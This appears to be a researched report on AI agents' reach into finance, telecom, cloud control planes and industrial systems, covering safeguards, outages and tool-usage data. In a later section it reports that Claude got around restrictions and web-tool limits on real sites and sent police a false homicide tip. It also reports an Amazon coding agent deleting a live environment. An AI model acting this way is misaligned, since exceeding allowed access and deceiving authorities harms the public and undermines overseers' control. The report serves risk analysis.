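Banks in Europe and Britain generally require two proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a fingerprint. This stops someone who has stolen only the password. It does little to stop an agent that the customer has logged in, because the proofs are genuine.

Payment limits work on agents as well as on people, as long as they cap the total amount. An agent with a cap of €100 per payment and no daily cap could still empty an account in small amounts. Second approvers catch errors that the rules don't cover, but they are slow, and a person who approves hundreds of routine payments may stop reading them. British banks can also hold a payment for up to four business days, but only if it looks suspicious.

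In August 2012, a software error led Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, to lose over $460 million, according to the American securities regulator, the SEC. The company had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth started sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. Knight checked each order but not the total, so in about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

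Each order came from an authorised member, so the exchanges accepted it. A rule in force since 2011 required brokers to have automatic checks that would block orders above set credit and capital limits. The SEC found that Knight's checks were inadequate and fined the company $12 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. An AI agent with a broker's access could fail in much the same way, and a limit on its total position would stop it whatever the cause.

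When single payments are worth millions, even a check that stops most of them can leave a very large loss. In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. Checks stopped about $850 million, or 89%, before it left the account. Bangladesh quickly recovered $20 million of the other $101 million, and got back about $15 million of the remaining $81 million later that year.

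Exchanges also have a safeguard for when prices fall very fast. American stock markets stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index drops by 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. Cryptocurrency markets have no equivalent that covers every exchange.

### When many agents do the same thing

Checks on a single account or company can't detect a problem that arises only when thousands of agents act together. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), from the committee that watches for threats to the British financial system, raised this kind of problem in November. Even if every agent did what its owner intended, the committee wrote, common responses to the same news could speed up movements of deposits and investments. That would leave banks and authorities less time to react.

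Bank runs are already fast without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew or tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, mostly online. Some of them hesitated or were asleep. Agents instructed to move savings at the first sign of trouble would not be delayed in these ways, and if many ran on the same few models, they might all detect the trouble at the same time.

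Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, similarly warned in a June speech that trading agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices swing more in a crisis (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She suggested that markets might need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that her colleague Jonathan Hall has also raised the possibility of collusion. In a simulation by Wharton business school researchers, trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices just by reacting repeatedly to each other's moves, 凤凰网 reports.

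So far the evidence for such effects comes mainly from simulations, which may leave out factors that would make real traders behave differently. The Bank of England is running more simulations with the BIS and Germany's central bank in a project called Logos. AI agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and the researchers look for the design choices that make them herd.

The IMF warned in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile under stress, and advised regulators to review trading halts. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. The 12 practices cover matters such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Most are for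 individual companies. In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, warned in December 2025 that agents might act without human approval or beyond what the user intended.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Banks and insurers told British regulators in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Their case has some force, because a broker is responsible for every order it sends, whether a person, an algorithm or an AI agent produced it, and limits on orders and payments work the same way for all three. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* argued in April 2025 that companies' risk management and existing supervision could help contain the risks from AI, including those from agents. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee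 also still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited.

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. By June her position seemed to be changing. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said in a speech, adding that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of insistence that existing rules were sufficient.

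The existing rules look stronger for an agent inside a regulated company, which must test it and answer for its mistakes, than for one that a customer brings from outside. The Bank of England says some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to accounts. Its committee wants regulators and industry to settle "rapidly" who is liable, and it wants records of which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. It also wants the authorities to assess whether safeguards for the whole system are adequate, because no single company can see what all the others' agents are doing.

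The FCA is also wary of writing new rules quickly. *The Mills Review*, which it published in July, says that rapid change is no reason to rush, although it expects risks to shift from single companies towards the whole system. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial companies, since a customer's agent may come from a company that is not a bank.

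## Telephone networks, internet routing and cloud services

Payments and pump settings travel over telephone lines and internet connections, and much of the software that sends them runs on rented computers in a cloud provider's data centre. Operators run these networks and cloud services by software command, so these systems have their own control interfaces. A bad command can also cut off equipment in every other sector that relies on the connection.

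A network fault led the US government to halt departures nationwide on 13 November 2026. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that instability spread at about 3:30 pm across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and that the halt lasted until 8:15 pm. L3Harris (2026), the contractor responsible for the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. A recent upgrade of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

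### Using a network and running one

Anyone with an account at a company such as Twilio can use the telephone network through software. To send a text message, a program passes the number and the text to the company's API, and the company forwards the message to the recipient's phone company. Calls work much the same way, with a recorded or AI-generated voice. Twilio alone had more than 325,000 active customer accounts at the end of 2024. AI agents can also post on social networks, through an API or by operating a web browser.

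Some rules limit automated calls and texts. American phone companies expect businesses to register before they send bulk texts from ordinary numbers. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the US law on robocalls, so callers generally need prior consent to use them. These rules work better against mass campaigns than against a single call from an AI agent, which a phone company can hardly tell from a person's.

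Operating a network means changing its routes, accounts or capacity, and a single command to do so can affect everyone who uses the network. Sending a message over the network affects whoever receives it but doesn't change the network itself.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcement, traffic for those addresses soon can't reach them, even though the servers there still work. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, accidentally withdrew some of the announcements for addresses that customers bring with them, because of a change in how it manages those addresses (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

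Phone companies are now opening a few of their functions to outside developers, mainly through Open Gateway, a programme of the mobile industry association GSMA. It started in 2023 with 21 operators, according to RCR Wireless' *API ambitions actualized*. By February 2026, the participants represented 292 networks and 80% of the world's mobile connections, but only 85 of those networks (29%) had commercially launched an API, according to GSMA's *Open Gateway 1Q26 Update* (2026).

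The number of launches is growing nonetheless. An early count in Converge Digest listed 94 launches in 21 markets, while TelecomTV's *Network programmability APIs offer monetisation opportunity for telcos* reports more than 300 in 65 markets, covering 20 kinds of API. But GSMA has folded its Open Gateway programme into two working groups amid concern about slow growth, according to TelcoTitans' *GSMA repositions Open Gateway programme after ‘successful three years’*.

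Most of these APIs only provide information. One confirms that a customer's phone number is genuine, and another lets a bank check whether the number has recently moved to a new SIM card, which can be a sign of fraud. GSMA's *From Ambition to Execution* names fraud prevention as the use that appeals most to developers. A few APIs can make changes, such as one that requests a steadier connection for live video, but the operator decides what a developer may request. An AI agent with access to all these APIs still couldn't reroute the operator's traffic.

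### The cloud control plane

Cloud customers have far more control over what they rent. They create, change and delete servers, storage and networks through an interface called the control plane.

Suppose the Dutch shop chain expects a rush of online orders and wants ten more servers. An engineer or a program sends the provider a request stating the server type, number and region. The provider checks who sent the request and whether that account's role, its set of permissions, allows it. The control plane then finds physical machines with spare capacity, starts ten virtual servers on them and connects these to the shop's private network. The new servers can be taking orders within minutes, without any work by staff in the data centre.

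A request to delete the shop's customer database takes the same route. Cloud providers offer backups and locks against deletion, but their customers often have to set these up. A coding agent that manages a company's servers may have a role that allows both requests.

The shop's engineer can reach only the shop's own systems, but the provider's engineers can make changes that affect thousands of customers. Customers also can't manage their systems if the control plane fails. On the night of 30 September 2026, customers had intermittent trouble managing several networking services on Microsoft's Azure cloud for almost six hours, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Some gateways also couldn't fetch their settings.

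Three companies receive most of the spending on cloud infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share of 61% was slightly below the 63% of a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), but quarterly spending with them rose from about $67 billion to $102 billion because the whole market grew by 55%, to $168 billion. Spending is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a hospital may rely on a booking system that costs very little to host.

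### How much telecom operators have automated

Telecom operators measure their automation on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by TM Forum, an industry association. According to Nokia's summary of the definitions, software at Level 3 helps people decide but still relies on their oversight, while at Level 4 it makes decisions itself.

Surveys disagree about how many operators have reached Level 4. The IBM Institute for Business Value, working with TM Forum, found that operators averaged 1.9 and only 6% were at Level 4, though 22% of executives expected to reach it within three years. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 20% of operators reported Level 4 or 5 in selected parts of their networks.

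The word "selected" probably explains much of the difference. Telecoms Tech News (2026) points out that the scale rates one defined job rather than a whole network. An operator could truthfully announce Level 4 for saving energy at its radio masts while its staff still approve every change to its main routes.

The number of announcements is rising. A TM Forum report from March 2026 describes a significant change since mid-2025, and Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* attributes it to a surge in the use of AI agents. China Mobile, an early adopter, reports steep cuts in maintenance costs and repair times. Other operators have commercial reasons to follow, because their networks are getting more complex and they face pressure to cut costs, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. All these figures come from operators or from companies and associations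 that promote automation, so they may be overstated.

ThousandEyes, which sells network monitoring, warns that agents with different goals could undo each other's work. One agent might repeatedly move traffic to a faster link while another moves it back to a cheaper one. Human operators can settle such a conflict by talking to each other. The warning is a prediction, but ordinary automation has already failed in a similar way.

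### Outages that began with one change

Four large outages give an idea of how far a single fault can spread, and of how hard it can be to reverse:

| Outage | Reach | Time to recover | Did staff have to go to the equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, July 2022 | More than 12 million customers in Canada | About 26 hours | Some had to travel to sites with working access |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Six days for 97% of them | Often, one computer at a time |
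| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Users of more than 3,500 companies' services | Between 14 and 15 hours | Amazon reported no need |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Millions of users worldwide | Almost 24 hours | Microsoft reported no need |

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, told the national regulator that its staff had removed a filter while upgrading the core of its network. The core routers then received far more routing information than they could handle and stopped working. Mobile phones, home internet and many emergency calls depended on the same core. Debit card payments failed across the country because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers too.

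Rogers' engineers normally managed the network through the network itself, so the outage cut them off along with the customers. Many also had Rogers phones and couldn't call each other. A review for the regulator by the consultancy Xona Partners found that the engineers took 14 hours to get to the records that pointed to the cause.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent them a faulty data file and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, millions of computers had loaded the file and were crashing every time they started, so many couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction. Someone had to restart these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, which took days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

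In the Amazon outage, software made the change, not a person. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon's review found that two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of a widely used database service. One copy was running late and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers restored them by hand within three hours, but other systems that depended on the database took until the next afternoon to recover. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide while it fixed the bug.

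The Microsoft outage required several conditions at once. *Post Incident Report* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a hidden Windows defect that made servers freeze under heavy load. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped. Once some servers froze, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere and the problem spread, which *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) calls a cascading failure.

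Britain's National Health Service couldn't use email or Teams for a day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reported. Microsoft brought services back gradually to keep them stable, which made the outage longer.

AI companies also depend on these networks and cloud services. OpenAI has described an outage that began when maintenance by an infrastructure provider removed network routes and requests between OpenAI's services started to fail. An AI agent that brought down a large part of a cloud might therefore shut itself down, unless it ran elsewhere.

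### Outages blamed on AI

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Customers lost access to a service for 13 hours.

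Amazon rejected this description. It attributed the interruption to user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and said any tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied that a second incident mentioned by employees had affected its cloud.

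The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the change, and an agent can delete a live system only if its role allows it. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems, so a person now checks access that the permissions had failed to restrict.

In March, Amazon acknowledged that an AI tool had contributed to one incident on its shopping site. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its systems for letting the mistake spread, and said none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code. The tool needed no permissions to contribute to the error, because a person acted on its advice.

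Suspicion of AI was much wider in November 2026, when Microsoft's outage, the halt to air traffic and trouble at several large banks came within five days. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that he believed AI was responsible, citing an industry contact he wouldn't name. But the aviation regulator, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase gave other explanations, and Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI agents, according to *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg he doubted the companies were being fully candid.

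AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Models now find software flaws so fast that companies are hurrying to fix them, and a hurried fix can break something else. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched fixes to the bank outages and to an outage at the National Security Agency. Bank of America had assigned 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff to fixing software flaws.

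Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb, however, told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that the outages were cascading failures of a kind that is decades old. Americans filed nearly 6 million problem reports with the tracking site Downdetector that week, the most in a year. Yet the site recorded only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, fewer than the typical five. On the available evidence, AI has increased the number of changes engineers have to make in a hurry, but no agent is known to have caused the November failures.

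### Staged changes, emergency access and the root key

The most common safeguard is to release a change in stages, so that engineers can stop it before it reaches everyone. Cloudflare releases changes to one of its main systems in waves, and did so more than 50 times in one week. At that pace, software presumably does much of the checking between waves, so staging limits the damage but may not involve a person. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike also promised to release its data files in stages.

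Upgrading a network in stages can also create false confidence. Rogers' upgrade had seven phases and failed in the sixth. Xona Partners found that Rogers had first rated the work as high risk, but under its procedure the rating dropped to low after the earlier phases went well, so the sixth got less scrutiny.

Separate emergency access would have helped Rogers more. Cloudflare had a similar weakness, because its engineers reach their equipment through security tools that run on Cloudflare's own network. It has revised its "break glass" procedures, which give staff emergency access when those tools fail. An intruder could also use this access, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the main route.

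Access to the internet's root key is under much stricter human control. The domain name system turns names such as a bank's web address into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that many of the answers are genuine. Computers verify each signing key with a higher one, up to a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps the root key on devices with no network connection, in safes at two guarded sites in California and Virginia.

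About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony. Each site has seven named volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must normally attend. ICANN's staff open the safes, and the volunteers unlock boxes containing the smart cards that activate the device. They follow a published script and use the root key to sign the working keys for the next few months, while witnesses watch and cameras stream the event. When a safe's lock jammed in February 2020, ICANN postponed the ceremony by four days while a locksmith drilled the safe open.

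An AI agent couldn't use the root key over a network, whatever logins it held. But the ceremony protects only the signatures. It doesn't stop a company from withdrawing its routes or deleting its own addresses, so it wouldn't have prevented any of these outages.

ICANN also relaxed the attendance rule in April 2020 because of the pandemic. Volunteers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff in tamper-evident bags and followed the ceremony by video. A small team in the room signed enough working keys to last nine months, so that nobody would need to travel again that year.

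## What AI agents are connected to

An AI model only produces text. To make a payment, delete a server or change a pump's set point, an agent needs a tool that turns its text into a command. An agent's tools therefore determine which control surfaces it can reach.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a water utility gives an agent two tools, one that reads a tank's level and one that changes its target. An MCP server offers both to the agent and connects them to the utility's supervisory system. A call usually goes like this:

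1. When the agent starts, its software asks the MCP server for a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a tank number and a level in metres. The software adds this to the text that the model reads.
2. Someone asks the agent to keep tank 4 fuller overnight. The model picks the tool whose description fits and writes a request containing the tool's name, the tank number and a target of 3.5 metres.
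3. The agent's software checks the request against its settings, which may allow the tool, block it or require a person's approval.
4. If the request passes, the software sends it to the MCP server, which uses its own login to change the target in the supervisory system.
5. The result comes back as text. The model reads it and decides what to do next, for instance to call the reading tool and see whether the water is rising.

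The utility can restrict the agent by leaving out the tool that changes the target, requiring a person's approval, or giving the MCP server a read-only account. The read-only account is the strongest protection because the supervisory system enforces it even if someone misconfigures the agent's software. An approval requirement is easier to remove. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off.

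### One bank's API or a whole browser

The two tank tools are narrow, meaning each works with one system and does only what its developer built it to do. A tool for one bank's API, for example, might only read balances and pay existing payees.

A general tool has no fixed purpose. An agent that controls a web browser can open any site, click and type. On sites where its user is logged in, it can do almost anything the user can. A tool that runs whatever code the agent writes is similarly open-ended.

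Many systems can be controlled through an ordinary web page, including home solar inverters, cloud services, bank accounts and the equipment at some plants. An agent with a browser and the right login could use these pages even if nobody had written a tool for inverters or pumps. General tools such as browsers are also harder to restrict than specialized ones. An owner can block a payment tool with one setting, but blocking payments in a browser requires software that can work out what each click will do.

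### 177,436 public tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied what agents can do by collecting 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had marked as a favourite, and entries that were not MCP servers, which left 19,388.

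An AI model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent.

The number of public tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Part of this growth is the spread of a new standard, MCP, which came out in November 2024. Developers had connected agents to software in other ways before then. The total is cumulative, so it presumably includes abandoned tools.

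Stein estimated how much people use the tools from download figures, which two large software package libraries had for 3,854 of the servers. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in those downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. The increase came largely from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general servers involved the ability to act.

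However, developers still publish more tools for reading than for acting. About half of published tools were for perception, and 36% were for action. The trend in downloads depends on a few very popular servers. In one of the two libraries, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads.

The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase is about the same as for tools in general, so payments don't seem to have become a larger part of what developers build. Stein describes these servers as able to execute payments, but according to the chart's caption, the count covers servers with any payment tools. It may therefore include some that only display payment information, which Stein classifies as a separate level.

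AI also helps write the tools. Among newly published servers, the share with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A system is therefore less likely to stay unconnected just because no programmer has time to write a tool for it.

### Few tools for industry

Most public tools are for people who write software or run computer systems:

| Kind of work | Servers | Tools | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
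|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 12,004 | 119,685 | 67% | 90% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 2,397 | 31,882 | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research | 1,273 | 8,989 | 5% | 3% |
| Transport and logistics | 190 | 1,358 | 0.8% | Under 1% |
| Industry and agriculture | 59 | 664 | 0.4% | Under 1% |
| Energy | 19 | 199 | 0.1% | Under 1% |

Transport, industry and energy together have 2,221 tools, or about 1.3% of the total. If action tools are as common in these sectors as they are overall, only about 800 can change anything, and some of those presumably book shipments or update records instead of running machines. This fits the evidence from plants, which mostly use AI to detect problems.

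Stein also looked for tools that could do serious harm if an agent misused them, and found relatively few from established companies outside finance. The collection does include servers for managing medication, filing tax returns and navigating drones. Tools for high-stakes jobs usually handle the safer parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The measure of stakes is rough because it rates the occupation rather than the tool, based on a survey that asked American workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer.

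### What the counts leave out

Stein's figures count downloads, and an agent may use a downloaded tool many times or never. Automated systems can also download the same package again each time they set up a new virtual computer. But the figures leave out connections that people add inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT, as well as tools that run on someone else's server. They probably also overrepresent programmers, since software and IT account for about 80% of the uses that Smithery records, compared with 90% of downloads.

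Another weakness of the share of action tools is that Stein assumed each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. Someone who installs a browser server only to read web pages is therefore also counted as using its tools for clicking and typing, which could make agents look more active than they are.

The biggest gap in the infrastructure data is private connections. A power company that connects an agent to its own supervisory system has no reason to publish the tool and good reasons to keep it secret. The 199 public energy tools therefore don't indicate how many energy companies have connected agents to their equipment, and Stein treats all the totals as a lower bound.

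To check the AI model's sorting, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. Agreement varied a lot:

| Question | Agreement with the AI model | Agreement among the people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool perceive, reason or act? | 81% | 0.7 |
| What kind of work is the server for? | 78% | 0.32 |
| Can the server make payments, and how directly? | 83% | 0.42 |
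| Is the server narrow or general? | 72% | 0.3 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The rise of action tools is better supported than the rise of general tools, because people often disagreed about what counts as general and the increase in general tools was only nine percentage points.

It is also hard to tell what people use general tools for. A browser tool is normally classified as software and IT, whether the agent uses it to test a website, pay a haulier or change the settings of an inverter. So 1.3% is the share of tools that developers made for transport, industry and energy, and the share of agents' actions that affect those sectors could be quite different. Stein expects this kind of monitoring to become less informative as general tools spread, and to stop working if agents start writing their own tools as they need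 them.

### How much agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines tool calls, which are closer to actual use than downloads are. The company randomly sampled 998,481 calls that its customers' agents had made through its API and used its AI model, Claude, to classify them. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up a few percent at most.

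About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample that covers only part of one company's traffic.

Claude had to infer all this from single calls, which didn't show whether a person reviewed the work later or whether an action was real. For instance, one group of calls involved moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory, and Anthropic can't rule out that the actions were simulated.

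People were less involved in harder tasks. They had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

Users also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, but by their 750th session the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This works well for code because a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it would work less well for an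 instant payment, which is final within seconds.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Surveys also suggest that most organisations keep agents on limited tasks. Stein cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues. Among those deploying agents, 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Stein also cites the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 67 deployed systems by Casper and colleagues. About three quarters of these systems specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer.

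All of this evidence is from early 2026 or before, and adoption has been rapid. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic said the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But more use doesn't necessarily mean less supervision. Very few of the British financial companies surveyed let agents act mostly alone.

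### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real systems, both in tests and during use by the company's own staff. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

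Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description (IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)). The tip was false, and Fortune reported that it was marked as spam.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also stopped giving Claude live web access in internal evaluations. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its assessment.

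Claude could contact the police with general web access alone, because the department had a form on its website. A count of specialised tools would have missed this connection.

### AI services that outsiders can reach

Besides industrial hosts, Censys counts AI software that accepts connections from the public internet. It found about 183,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, and over 294,000 in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive dates the newer figure to early 2026, but Censys says the increase took nine months, which would date the figure to about July.

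These figures measure how many AI services outsiders can contact, not how much equipment those services can control. The 43 tools include programs for running AI models as well as for building agents, and many installations may have no tools for taking actions. The count also excludes any agent behind a company's login, even one that can control a whole plant.

The growth is still a security concern because some of these services store the keys to other services. An intruder who took over such a service might be able to use whatever its owner had connected to it. Censys reports that some of the products with the most serious security flaws are also among the fastest growing.

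### Hiring people through software

Agents can also act in places with no network connection by paying people to go there. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets an agent search for workers by skill, location and price, post a task through an API or MCP server, and pay when the work is done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 people signed up.

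There is far less work than the number of sign-ups suggests. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found 303 listings on 20 February, 99 of which came through the API or MCP server. People may have posted some of those 99, and the researchers would have missed any agent that posted through a browser. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, many of them for small social media tasks, but only about 295 places seem to have been filled. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no workers.

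By 31 May the site had more listings, but requesters had cancelled over half of them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and 531 had the status "cancelled". Removing advertisements and other irrelevant posts left 779 tasks, nearly half of which (48.5%) required someone to do something in the physical world.

Only 72 of the 779 tasks had a requester labeled as an agent or bot, and those came from 20 account names. Three quarters of the 72 involved physical action, often research fieldwork. But nobody has verified the labels, and they are probably unreliable. In February, every listing posted through the API or MCP server had been labeled "human".

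WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services to AI agents for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of a start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

Two rival sites were almost empty in May and still had only four open listings between them in August. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, says researchers need to repeat the RentAHuman measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalising from them.

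Freight provides better evidence that agents can direct physical work. C.H. Robinson's agents already phone hauliers and book appointments for drivers, who are used to taking instructions from a dispatcher. A stranger hired online can deliver flowers or photograph a shop, but has much less access than these drivers or a utility's own staff. They don't have the key to a pump station and wouldn't know how to run one.

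## What industrial incidents show about access and damage

In 2000, a man who had helped install the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used them to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers after the council turned him down for a job. This is one of the first publicly known cases of someone deliberately causing physical harm through a control system. His existing knowledge of the system helped him do it.

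Cases like this are the best available guide to what an AI agent might do with similar access, and to what might stop it. They mostly involve human intruders, but an agent would have to deal with the same pumps, protective equipment and staff. These are the best-known cases since then, along with the main ones from 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Place | System | Physical effect | Duration | What restored service |
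|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet) | Uranium enrichment plant | Probably about 1,000 ruined centrifuges | Months | New centrifuges |
| December 2015 | Ukraine | Three electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours | Staff switched substations back on by hand |
| December 2016 | Kyiv, Ukraine | Transmission substation | Part of the city lost power | About an hour | Staff switched equipment back on by hand |
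| 2017 | Saudi Arabia | Safety system of a petrochemical plant | The plant shut down safely | No official figure | Restart after an investigation |
| February 2021 | Oldsmar, Florida | Water treatment plant | None (possibly not an attack) | Minutes | An operator reversed the change |
| May 2021 | Eastern United States | Colonial Pipeline's office network | The company stopped its fuel pipeline | Five days | The company restarted it |
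| April 2025 | Bremanger, Norway | Dam valve | Extra water flowed into a river | About four hours | Staff closed the valve |
| December 2025 | Poland | Wind and solar farms, heat and power plants | Farms lost contact with grid operators, but there was no blackout | No blackout | Owners repaired or replaced control equipment |
| March 2026 | Jordan | Wheat silos | None known | None known | Not needed |
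| July 2026 | At least 12 American states | Water and wastewater systems | Pressure loss and flooding at some sites | Varied | Manual operation |
| July 2026 | Britain | Small power plant | The plant went offline | Four days | Unknown |
| October 2026 | France | Refrigeration at about 700 shops | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires | Varied | Shop staff and refrigeration engineers |

### Short, local trouble

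Someone who can reach a control system but knows little about it usually causes a brief problem in one place. In Norway, an intruder fully opened a dam's valve, and nearly 500 extra litres of water a second ran out for about four hours before anyone noticed. The riverbed could carry many times that amount, and nobody was hurt. The intruder controlled the valve completely, but the valve's size and the river below it limited the damage. The head of Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers and said that such attacks are meant to spread fear.

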